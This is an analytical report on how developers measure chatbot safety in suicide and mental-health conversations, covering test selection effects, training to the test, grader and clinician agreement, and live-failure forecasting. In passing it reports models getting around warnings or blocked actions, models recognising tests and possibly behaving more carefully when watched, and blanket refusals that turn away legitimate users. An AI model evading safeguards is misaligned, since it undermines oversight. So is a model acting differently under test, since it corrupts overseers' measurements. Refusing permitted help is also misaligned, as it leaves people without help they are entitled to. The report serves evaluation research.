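### Why companies cannot be ranked

Scores from two companies are even harder to compare than one company's scores over time. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish results for long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI counts compliant replies, whereas Anthropic counts conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of giving an acceptable reply each time, and a conversation has 20 replies. If failures are independent, the chance of a conversation with no failures is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. OpenAI's method would give this model 97% and Anthropic's would give it 54%, the same as Claude Mythos 5's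 score in July. In practice failures cluster, so the score under Anthropic's method would be somewhat higher, but the gap would still be large.

The companies also hold replies to different standards, and Anthropic's is more demanding. Each company writes its own policy, draws on its own users' conversations and designs its own simulated user. Even if a score of 0.90 from one and 90% from the other were both accurate, a reader could not tell which chatbot would be safer for a suicidal person.

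In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also split a combined test for suicide, self-harm and disordered eating into two, according to *Section 8*, the outside summary of that card. Scores from the old combined test therefore have no exact successor. Anthropic's later results show why the split matters, since Claude Fable 5.1 was noticeably weaker on disordered eating than on suicide and self-harm.

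Other large developers publish less that can be compared. Google's 2025 model cards for Gemini gave the change in policy violations from one model to the next, but pooled it across its content rules, so readers could not isolate self-harm. xAI's card for Grok 4 that year included a rate of sycophancy. Meta's Llama Guard, a model that screens messages to and from a chatbot, has a category for suicide and self-harm, but recognizing a dangerous message is a different skill from answering it well. None of these figures measures the share of crisis conversations that a chatbot handles properly, so they cannot show whether that share changed between releases.

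## Whether tests built from old failures favour the new model

The choice of questions can favor one model even when both take the same test. OpenAI builds its crisis tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the questions are based partly on an older model's mistakes but usually not on the new model's.

OpenAI has acknowledged this effect for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules. In the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, two older models refused fewer jailbreaks than Astra did. OpenAI called this "expected", because it had used prompts designed to beat earlier models. OpenAI says the difficulty of its crisis tests is reflected in the scores, but it doesn't say that this lowers older models' scores more.

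### How the selection effect works

Suppose two models, A and B, each respond to the same 10,000 crisis conversations and each fail 1,000 of them, so they are equally safe. Both fail 400 of the same conversations, and each fails 600 that the other passes. The developer then builds a hard test from the 1,000 conversations that A, the older model, failed. A scores 0% and B scores 60%. The 600 conversations that only B fails are not on the test, so they don't lower its score.

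B could even be the more dangerous model. If it failed 1,500 of the 10,000 conversations, including the same 400, it would still score 60%.

B's score depends only on the overlap, meaning the share of A's failures that B repeats. If the overlap is *s*, B scores 1 − *s*. With both models still failing 1,000 conversations each, the results are:

| Overlap | A's score | B's score | B's failures missing from the test |
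|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 900 |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 600 |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | 300 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If the two models' failures were unrelated, chance would produce an overlap of 10%. The more alike the models are, the smaller B's false advantage is.

Taking cases from several models also helps. If the developer pools the failures of A and B, the test has 1,600 conversations. Each model passes the 600 that only the other failed, so both score 37.5%, which correctly shows a tie. But a third model, C, that contributed no cases would still have an advantage. Suppose C also fails 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations, including 400 that A fails and 400 that B fails, with 200 failed by all three. C would pass 1,000 of the 1,600 conversations and score 62.5%. Its false lead over A and B would be 25 points, compared with 60 points over A on a test made only from A's failures.

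In practice, A would not score 0%, because its replies vary from run to run. If A repeated 80% of its failures when the developer reran it, it would score 20%, and B's false lead in the original example would shrink to 40 points.

### How large the effect probably is

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect in 18 language models on four standard tests of language understanding. The researchers used one model at a time to remove the questions it found easy, then scored all the models on what was left. The filtered tests were harder for almost every model. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Filtering most affected the model used to do it. Nearly every model fell in the ranking on a test filtered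 with itself, usually by several places, and none rose.

The models in that study were much smaller than today's chatbots, and the questions were not about crises. On two of the four tests, the stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering. So a test built from one model's failures can show real differences, but it is a poor way to judge that model.

OpenAI has not named the models whose failures it used for its crisis tests, but an older model's score gives a rough idea of how much a test is tilted against it, because a model tested on its own failures should score close to zero. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed 77% of OpenAI's self-harm test, so it cannot have reliably failed most of those conversations. It passed only 27% of the test for psychosis and mania, compared with 92% for the October version, so that test could be tilted against it much more.

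Even so, selection is unlikely to explain most of that jump. By OpenAI's figures, the August version failed 72.7% of the conversations and the October version 7.4%, so the October version repeated at most about a tenth of the August version's failures. If the two were equally safe overall, their failures would have to be almost unrelated. That is implausible for versions of one model released seven weeks apart. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, tend to make more of the same errors. That study mainly measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, which isn't quite the same as how often they fail the same crisis conversations. Still, the October version probably did better mostly because OpenAI had trained it on this kind of conversation.

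The new model's advantage should fade once both models in a comparison are newer than the ones whose failures supplied the test cases. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 on the mental health test, below the 0.944 scored by the older October version of GPT-5. When a new model does worse on a test that favours it, the drop is more believable than a gain of the same size would be.

However, the tests would again favour the new model if OpenAI added its latest models' failures to them between releases. Each model's score would drop shortly before its successor came out, and the successor would look like a big improvement. This is another possible reason GPT-5.5's score on the dynamic mental health test fell sharply between April and July 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

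### When the old replies are part of the test

Many of the fixed conversations also contain the older model's bad replies. For this reason, OpenAI describes its offline tests as "closer to a 'worst case'" than ordinary use. Anthropic does something similar when it prefills conversations. It evidently chose those about suicide and self-harm partly because Claude had responded badly, since it wrote that its sycophancy test, by contrast, did not filter for inappropriate replies. Selection may therefore explain part of Claude Opus 4.5's large lead over Opus 4.1 on the prefilled suicide and self-harm test. Anthropic hasn't said whether Opus 4.1 wrote any of the replies in that test. If it did, it was at a further disadvantage, because a model that has made a mistake is likely to continue in the same way.

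Prefilling can also make a new model look worse than it is. Suppose an older model spent thirty messages agreeing with a user that his neighbors were spying on him. A newer model might have questioned the idea at the start. The test would penalize it for failing to repair damage it would not have caused. But a prefilled test would also miss any new mistakes the model might make early in a conversation, such as treating a frightened user so coldly that he leaves.

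Dynamic tests avoid this problem because the tested model writes all of its own replies. Selection still affects them, since OpenAI also built them around its models' past failures.

### Training to the test

Even if a developer chooses its test cases fairly, the score can be misleading if it trained the new model on something too close to the test. The most serious problem is training on the test conversations themselves, because the model could learn the right answers to those cases without getting better at others. Training on different conversations from the same source is a milder problem. A model trained on hundreds of conversations about planted thoughts should do well on another fifty, but it may still handle a manic user's business plan badly.

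The mildest way a test can favour the new model is by using the same rules for training and scoring, as OpenAI does with its taxonomies. If a taxonomy says that a reply to a delusional user should gently contradict the belief and suggest professional help, a model trained on that rule will learn to do both, and the grader will pass it even if the wording drives the user away. Training on the rules is legitimate, because OpenAI wants the model to follow them. But OpenAI finished writing them after it released the August version of GPT-5, so that version could not have learned them, and part of the October gain reflects familiarity with the rules.

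OpenAI's November 2025 scores suggest that this familiarity matters a lot. GPT-5 Thinking, the slower reasoning model, scored 0.466 on the mental health test, less than half the score of the October version of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI had described the two models in its release notes as equally good at handling sensitive conversations. Either the test greatly exaggerated the difference between a model trained on the new rules and one that probably wasn't, or the notes were wrong and OpenAI had been sending users in distress to a model that failed more than half of the test's difficult cases.

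The same question applies to the 50% improvement that OpenAI reported for long conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the improvement was only 16% for threats to other people. OpenAI did not say how similar the test conversations were to the training data, so it is hard to tell whether the model learned to recognize danger in general or only the kinds that OpenAI had included in both.

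### What the developers say about held-out data

The usual safeguard is to test the model on held-out data, which the developer has kept out of training. OpenAI reports doing this in other areas. In the May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant, it described a set of 350 virology questions as "fully held-out" and a set of questions about biological threats as "uncontaminated". For GPT-6 Astra, it reported that half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. After Astra had finished training, OpenAI also built some new tests of whether the model respects restrictions.

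OpenAI did not say in those cards that it holds its tests for self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance out of training. It may well do so without mentioning it, but it tells readers when its virology questions are held out and could easily do the same for its suicide tests. Anthropic's December 2025 post explains that Claude learns from human feedback and from data based on Anthropic's ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts, but not whether the test conversations are separate from the training data.

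*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October card for updates to those models, lists a new test, MentalHealthBench. Models trained before a test existed can't have been trained to it, but their scores could still be misleadingly low if the test cases were chosen from their failures.

Held-out conversations would rule out memorized answers, but a model could still score well by learning rules that the grader also uses. Checking for this requires cases from another source and a different judge.

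### Whether safety gains carry over to new tests

Research on other kinds of test has had mixed results. Phang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on questions designed to make a model fail improved its results on other tests of that kind but worsened them on unrelated material. They also cite a study in which many rounds of such training produced better models. A developer that keeps training on its models' latest failures is doing something similar, which is a reason for some optimism.

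OpenAI's safety results outside crisis conversations are also encouraging, because they show that safety training can carry over to new situations. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against held-out jailbreak attackers that were quite different from those used in training. In a test that OpenAI built after Astra's training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a warning or a blocked action in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. Similarly, when Anthropic trained Claude on conversations about relationships, sycophancy also fell in other kinds of advice.

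Crisis conversations may be harder, though. To resist a jailbreak, a model mostly has to recognize a forbidden request and decline it. With a suicidal user, it has to judge how much danger the person is in and keep them talking, and declining to engage can be a failure. Neither company has published a before-and-after comparison using crisis conversations that it says it kept out of training.

### How well the developers' replies answer the objection

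Clinicians also preferred OpenAI's new model. Their ratings are good evidence against training to the test, because a psychiatrist can reject a reply that follows the taxonomy but would not help. They don't settle the question, though, because these clinicians came from the same network that wrote ideal replies and reviewed OpenAI's definitions.

The clinicians' ratings are weaker evidence against the selection objection. OpenAI described the conversations they rated as "challenging" but did not explain how it chose them. If it took them from GPT-4o's failures, selection alone could have produced a large measured improvement. In the earlier example, A fails 80% of the test when the developer runs it again and B fails 40%. That is a relative reduction of 50%, within the 39% to 52% range the clinicians reported, even though A and B are equally safe.

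The estimates from live traffic are the best response to the objection about how test cases were selected, because they cover whatever users write and so include a new model's new mistakes. They are less helpful for checking whether OpenAI trained the model to the test, because OpenAI also uses its taxonomies to decide which live replies count as failures.

The July 2026 forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol also avoids selecting conversations for their failures, because OpenAI sampled past conversations uniformly. The predicted fall in replies that broke the mental health policy was roughly 40%. The dynamic test in the same card showed a 95% fall, or about half if GPT-5.5's April score is the baseline. The forecast is uncertain and the methods differ in other ways, but we would expect the forecast to show a smaller fall if hard tests exaggerate improvement.

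OpenAI's other reply is that only hard tests can still detect change, and the arithmetic largely supports it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from *a* to *b*, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about this many replies from each model:

*n* = 7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

Detecting a fall in failures from 0.03% to 0.02%, the rates in OpenAI's forecast, requires about 392,000 replies from each model. On a hard test where failures fall from 30% to 20%, it requires about 290. Only a test of the second size is small enough for clinicians to read the replies. Models also quickly reach near-perfect scores on easy tests. On the dynamic mental health test in the May 2026 card, the three newest models scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.999.

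But a test can be hard without being built mainly from one older model's failures. OpenAI could ask clinicians to write difficult cases without looking at any model's replies, or run each new model on the original pool of conversations and add its failures to the test before comparing scores. Phang and colleagues suggest using several different models to choose the questions, but warn that this would cost more and would still select too many questions on which human judges disagree. Such disagreement is a particular problem for crisis tests, because OpenAI's clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the replies they rated.

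## Who decides that a response has failed

A crisis score measures how closely a model's replies match the developer's own definition of a good reply. The developer sometimes changes that definition, and relies on clinicians or a model grader to apply it. A score can therefore change because the definition, the graders or the model changed.

### The developer's definition

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it around the time of the October 2025 update, and one version is dated 27 October, the same day as the before-and-after figures. OpenAI said the changes made longstanding goals more explicit. Those goals are for ChatGPT to support users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress, respond safely and with empathy to possible delusions or mania, and pay closer attention to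 indirect signs of suicide risk.

OpenAI therefore changed its grading rules and its model at about the same time, and it graded both versions of GPT-5 by the new rules. Where it had earlier tests, scoring both versions by the old rules as well would show how much of the gain came from replies that are better by either standard.

Most clinicians would probably endorse the new goals, but people can disagree about how to apply them. Two journalists objected to the closing question in OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI. That reply would presumably pass under OpenAI's taxonomy, but a grader who agreed with the journalists would fail it.

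The definition of failure also depends on the user's age. OpenAI sets stricter thresholds on emotional reliance and eating disorders for users under 18, so a reply that is acceptable for an adult could fail for a teenager. OpenAI has its own interests too, since its Model Spec lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. This goal usually favors safe replies, but giving a lonely user a hotline number and ending the conversation might protect the company better than it helps the user.

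### How far clinicians agree

OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, and called this reliability "fair". The percentages are less impressive than they look, because two people who rated replies by tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both raters call a share *b* of the replies undesirable, then *p*ₑ = *b*² + (1 − *b*)². OpenAI did not publish *b*, and the result depends heavily on it:

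| Share of replies rated undesirable | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The 71% agreement in the bottom row is barely better than chance, because two clinicians who each rejected one reply in five at random would agree 68% of the time.

OpenAI's use of the word "fair" may be a clue. By a common convention, it means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. OpenAI may have used the word loosely, but if it followed this convention, its clinicians rated between 18% and 41% of the replies undesirable. (The arithmetic also allows 59% to 82%, which would be a terrible result for both models.) GPT-4o's failure rate would then be well above 10%, and the clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o would be more precise than the worst case calculated earlier.

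Clinicians sometimes disagree about more than small matters. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) evaluated VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Six clinicians at Spring Health, the mental health company that also employs the researchers, rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They did not know which chatbot they were rating, while OpenAI did not say whether its clinicians knew.

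The clinicians rated five aspects of each conversation, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human help. Any two clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.77. But the most common disagreement was between a rating of best practice and one of high potential for harm.

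The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an earlier round of testing in which clinicians gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the aspect they rated. They reached the higher agreement in the later study after training together and using a form with 30 defined items. OpenAI could probably raise its clinicians' agreement in the same way, although agreement on a rubric doesn't show that the rubric is right.

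### How accurate model graders are

OpenAI's system cards do not report how often its graders agree with clinicians on crisis conversations, so the best evidence comes from outside the company. Bentley and colleagues had four language models rate the same 90 conversations with the same form. Each model agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.77 and 0.82.

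The models did less well at spotting danger. They missed between 15% and 23% of the cases where the clinicians' consensus was high potential for harm. Compared with individual clinicians' ratings, GPT-4o, one of these models, missed about 19% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged about 6% of the others. That was an improvement on the earlier version, whose grader never used the most severe rating, though clinicians had used it 7% of the time.

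These errors are also hard to average out, because rerunning a test mostly repeats them. When the researchers ran the same grader five times, it gave nearly identical ratings (an alpha of at least 0.92). Different graders agreed less (0.78 overall), so a developer that replaces its grader can expect scores to shift even if the written policy stays the same.

A grader may also judge one chatbot more accurately than another. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o itself and 0.71 on conversations with Gemini 3, a newer Google model, though there were only 30 conversations for each chatbot. Other graders showed a similar pattern, so the gap may have more to do with the chatbots' style than with favoritism. Clinicians had also found long, many-sided replies harder to rate consistently. The gap is still a problem for before-and-after comparisons, which assume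 that the grader is equally accurate on the old and new models.

Research on other kinds of conversation has found similar results. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of model graders and clinicians on medical questions, cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time about which chatbot reply was better. The 2023 research also found that model graders tend to favor longer answers and their own writing. OpenAI adjusts its general health scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a rubric. Length should help less on its crisis tests, where a reply fails if it contains anything forbidden.

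OpenAI has admitted several grader errors. Besides the wrongly failed replies on its self-harm image test, it attributed part of GPT-5.2 Instant's drop on a jailbreak test to "grader issues". In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, below GPT-5.4 Thinking's 0.943. OpenAI explained that the low score came from requests to translate offensive text, which its policy allows. By July, GPT-5.5 had a perfect 1.000 on the merged hate test, ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking. But OpenAI had apparently copied the older model's score from April, so the correction may have raised only GPT-5.5's score.

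In all three cases the grader had been too strict, and OpenAI noticed because a score was disappointing. None of its explanations mentions checking the replies that passed, which could include some that missed signs of suicidal intent. A company that rereads only the failures can only correct its scores upward.

Anthropic says people spot-check the judge model in its automated audit for sycophancy. It has not published how many transcripts they read or how often they overruled the judge, so the checks show that Anthropic takes the problem seriously but not how accurate the judge is.

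### How grading errors change a comparison

Like detection errors in live traffic, grading errors can hide a real improvement or create a false one. If a model truly fails a share *f* of the time, the grader misses a share *m* of the failures, and it wrongly fails a share *w* of the good replies, the measured failure rate is

*f*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *f*)*w*

The table shows four invented comparisons. The third uses GPT-4o's approximate error rates from the VERA-MH study.

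| Grader | True failure rate, old → new model | Measured failure rate | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 20% → 5% | 20% → 5% | 75% |
| Is wrong 15% of the time in both directions | 20% → 5% | 29% → 18.5% | 36% |
| Misses 19% of failures, wrongly fails 6% of good replies | 20% → 5% | 21% → 9.8% | 54% |
| Misses 20% of the old model's failures and 60% of the new model's | 10% → 10% | 8% → 4% | 50% |

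In the second row, a grader that is wrong 15% of the time makes a 75% improvement look like 36%. Most of the new model's measured failures are good replies that the grader marked as failures.

Random mistakes by OpenAI's clinicians may have made the measured improvement smaller than the true one. If every reply had a correct verdict, and each clinician independently got it wrong 13% to 18% of the time, two clinicians would agree 71% to 77% of the time, which is the range OpenAI reported. The true improvement over GPT-4o would then be larger than the 39% to 52% that the clinicians measured. But this holds only if the disagreements are mistakes. If clinicians disagree because they have different views of good care, there is no correct verdict, and a different panel might find a different improvement.

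The second row can't describe OpenAI's model graders, at least on the tests with the highest scores, because a grader that wrongly failed 15% of good replies could not have given GPT-5.2 Instant a score of 1.000 on the dynamic mental health test. Almost all the remaining errors on such tests must be failures that the grader missed. If it misses the same share of failures for both models, the relative reduction is correct, but both models look safer than they are.

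The last row is the dangerous case, because the new model is as unsafe as the old one but appears to fail half as often, since its failures are harder to spot. Training on the taxonomies could produce this pattern, because it should remove more of the failures they describe clearly than of the ones they don't. For example, a model might stop agreeing outright that a user's neighbors are spying on him but still help him plan how to catch them. No published evidence shows that this has happened. The best way to find out would be to have clinicians read replies that the grader had passed.

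### Replies that are safe but unhelpful

A model can also avoid breaking a policy by saying very little. Suppose a developer tests 100 dangerous conversations and the old model breaks the policy in 20 of them. The developer then trains a new model to decline any conversation that mentions suicide and give a hotline number. If the policy forbids only harmful content, the compliance score rises from 0.80 to 1.00. But the new model also turns away a nurse asking about warning signs, a novelist, and a man who wants to talk about his brother's suicide. It may also be worse for suicidal users, who could take the refusal as a rejection after confiding in the chatbot.

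The usual way to guard against excessive caution is to test harmless requests too and publish how often the model refuses them, as Anthropic did for single messages in December 2025. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations, refusing too much lowers the main score, so a model can't improve its score simply by becoming more cautious.

OpenAI was slower to report refusal rates for harmless requests beside its crisis scores. Its cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 Instant don't include them, so readers can't tell from the model-graded tests alone whether some of the gains since October 2025 came from extra caution. The clinicians' ratings offer some reassurance about the October update, because the clinicians judged whether replies were desirable and would probably have marked down a cold one.

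OpenAI checked for side effects in May 2026, when it gave ChatGPT short notes about warning signs from a user's earlier conversations. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. This is useful evidence about ordinary chats, but unnecessary caution is most likely to affect people who talk about suicide without being in danger.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. This is the right kind of comparison, because a model that had only become more cautious would have gained on one measure and lost on the other. However, OpenAI described the result for requests in general, so the result doesn't show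 whether Astra also became less cautious in harmless conversations about suicide or mental health.

Refusal is the most obvious kind of unhelpful reply, and model graders may miss subtler ones. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three model graders rated 95 simulated emergency-care conversations. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the chatbot had given in to the patient (kappa of about 0.94 to 0.96). But one physician thought the chatbot had avoided the issue in 5 conversations and the other in 10, while the panel found none. These conversations were not about suicide, but a chatbot can dodge a suicidal user's question in much the same way.

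VERA-MH has a middle rating for replies that are poor but unlikely to cause harm, such as robotic or repetitive replies, or lists of resources too long for a distressed person to take in. The clinicians gave this rating 34% of the time and the best-practice rating 31% of the time. Both kinds of reply would probably pass a test that only checks for unsafe replies, so a model that improved from the middle rating to best practice would not score any higher on it.

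## Whether better test scores mean fewer failures in real conversations

Even with fair test cases and an accurate grader, a higher score would not prove that people in crisis get better replies. Counting bad replies in real conversations before and after an update would test this directly, but that is hard even for a company with hundreds of millions of users, because so few conversations involve a crisis.

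### Why live failures are hard to count

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. (Its estimate of 0.15% of weekly users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent.) Suppose OpenAI runs an A/B test comparing an old model with a new one, with 2 million messages in each arm. Each arm would contain about 1,000 messages with signs of suicide risk. If the old model answers 5% of them badly, it gives about 50 bad replies.

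Suppose the new model is worse and gives 57 bad replies. Two arms running the same model would differ by seven or more about half the time, so OpenAI could not tell this rise from chance. The difference would become statistically significant at about 71 bad replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 5% to 5.7%, OpenAI would need about 32 million messages in each arm.

Even this is optimistic, because it treats every message as independent. People in crisis often send many messages. If the 1,000 messages came from 100 people, and the model kept misjudging a person's situation once it had misjudged it, OpenAI would learn little more from the trial than from one with 100 messages.

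Large changes are much easier to detect. A 65% fall, which OpenAI claimed for live traffic in October 2025, would cut the 50 bad replies to about 18, and chance would almost never produce that. The rarity of bad replies is therefore a good reason to doubt live trials that find no difference between two models, but the reduction OpenAI claimed is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

The company also has to find the relevant messages. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000. In a million messages, a detector that caught 99% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 99 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real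 cases, probably the indirect ones that a chatbot is also most likely to miss.

### Where live results and tests disagree

OpenAI published early live results for GPT-5.1 in November 2025, alongside its scores on the hard offline tests. The table compares each GPT-5.1 model with its GPT-5 predecessor, which for Instant is the October version. The last column includes OpenAI's description of its statistical confidence.

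| Model | Area | Hard offline tests | Early live results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Suicide and self-harm | Slightly better | No change (low confidence) |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Psychosis and mania | Worse | Slightly better (low) |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Emotional reliance | Worse | Worse (low) |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Suicide and self-harm | Same on intent, worse on instructions | Better (low) |
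| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Psychosis and mania | Better | Slightly better (low) |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better (high) |

The offline tests and the live results point in opposite directions in three of the six rows. Five of the live results are too uncertain to be much evidence, but the only one with high confidence contradicts the offline test.

OpenAI reported similar disagreements between test and live results on self-harm in March, May and August 2026, when GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse or no better on its offline tests than the models they replaced. Each time, OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable self-harm responses in its live experiments. In March it promised to investigate the disparity, and it repeated the promise almost word for word in May and August without reporting any findings.

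A finding of "no increase" is more reassuring when the trial is larger and when the increase it needed to detect is larger. OpenAI did not publish the size of its trial. In March, the new model's failure rate on the fixed self-harm test was 36% higher. If live failures had risen by as much, the invented trial above would have had 68 bad replies instead of 50, and only about a 40% chance of a significant result. In August, the share of bad replies on the dynamic test had tripled. A rise from 50 to 150 would be obvious in a trial of the same size, so the August result is better evidence that live failures did not rise as much as the test suggested, though it does not rule out a smaller rise.

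### Which result to believe

There are good reasons to trust the live results. The fixed tests contain long conversations in which older models have already made mistakes, and the dynamic tests use simulated users that OpenAI designed to be adversarial. A model could do worse on these tests and still handle ordinary crisis messages as well as before. OpenAI also runs the offline tests without the additional ChatGPT safeguards that protect people in a live trial.

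But a live average can hide a decline in the most dangerous conversations. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 crisis messages in a trial are as difficult as those in the offline test, and the new model fails 10.5% of them instead of 8%. Bad replies to those messages would rise from 4 to about 5. No trial of that size could detect one extra failure, even though the people sending these messages may be the users at greatest risk. A trial lasting a few weeks would also miss harm that builds up over months, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot.

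Both kinds of evidence may therefore be right. The live results suggest that a typical user in crisis was probably not much worse off with the newer models, while the tests suggest that those models handled the hardest conversations worse. OpenAI could check this by publishing separate live results for long conversations, or for those in which a user had already shown signs of risk.

Tests can also make a model look better than it is in use, because models can often distinguish tests from real conversations and might behave more carefully when they recognize a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real conversations and tests. It recognized at least 98.9% of the tests in every group and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. Those tests covered coding, mathematics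 and deception, not crises. Tests that OpenAI builds from real conversations are probably harder to recognize, but a simulated user's messages might still reveal the test.

### Forecasting failures from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to combine the realism of live trials with the safety of testing before release, using a method it calls deployment simulation. The company published early research on the method in December 2025 and piloted it for a release the following March, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The July 2026 forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol used the same method. The new model writes the next reply in a random sample of recent conversations, and a model grader counts the policy violations. After release, OpenAI can check the forecast's accuracy by running the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

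Because the sample is random, it is mostly recipes, code and homework, with a few crisis messages in roughly their natural proportion. The method therefore gives an absolute failure rate.

OpenAI acknowledges several weaknesses in its forecasts. What users write changes over time, and so do OpenAI's tools for processing it. The simulation also can't fully recreate the settings of the original conversations. In April 2026, OpenAI warned that its estimates sometimes had "significant biases", after finding that GPT-5.4 Thinking's simulated failure rates differed from its real ones. The forecasts also leave out ChatGPT's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected the true rates to be lower than forecast.

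Two further limits matter for crises. The new model writes only one reply, so the simulation cannot show a conversation gradually getting worse because of the model's own behavior. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, wrote that simulating several turns had not meaningfully improved their estimates in early experiments, but a method that works for most kinds of misbehavior could still fail for this one. They also excluded Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not save to a user's history and which people may well prefer for talking about suicide.

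### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared simulated and real failure rates for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including unsafe help with self-harm, across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the live results.

The simulation was good at telling common failures from rare ones. Its forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.75 on average, but some were much further off, and the worst was too low by a factor of 21. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each failure rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

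The simulation predicted large changes much better than OpenAI's hard tests did. In 13 cases, the live rate of a policy violation changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the hard tests in 7. The hard tests therefore look little better than chance, but three of their six misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change.

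None of these large changes involved self-harm, so the advantage may not apply there. For self-harm, both methods predicted the right direction in two of three releases, and in the third the live rate barely moved. The simulation also predicted the live rate poorly. It forecast 1.3 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, but the live rate was 5.0. For GPT-5.4, it forecast 5.5 and the live rate was 3.7. An estimate the researchers calculated from the hard-test scores, 4.5, was closer.

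In July 2026, OpenAI improved the method by forecasting changes from simulations of both the new model and the old one, so that errors affecting both simulations would largely cancel out. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors mostly in the rarest categories. Crisis failures are among the rarest, so forecasts about them are still less reliable than the median suggests.

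Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues also ran it on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The errors were larger, averaging a factor of 2.44, but the simulation still correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would do better.

### What happened to live failure rates

The study also includes live failure rates for four successive models, measured with the same graders. Unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 fell 34% between August 2025 and March 2026, from 5.6 for GPT-5 Thinking to 5.5 for GPT-5.1, 5.0 for GPT-5.2 and 3.7 for GPT-5.4. Over the same four models, the failure rate on the hard self-harm test fell 75%, from 5.1% to 1.3%.

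The decline in real conversations is encouraging, but it could be partly or wholly due to chance. The researchers sampled about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, so a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 means only about 26 failures. The true rate could plausibly be from 2.4 to 5.4, a range that includes GPT-5.2's 5.0. They also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than between one model and the next.

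These rates sound tiny because most messages have nothing to do with self-harm. If about 50 in every 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimated, then 3.7 unsafe replies would be roughly one for every 14 such messages. This comparison is very rough because the 50 covers all of ChatGPT and the 3.7 covers only Thinking models. Some unsafe replies may also go to users who show no sign of risk themselves, and some may be grading errors. But the comparison suggests that failures in these conversations were not extremely rare.

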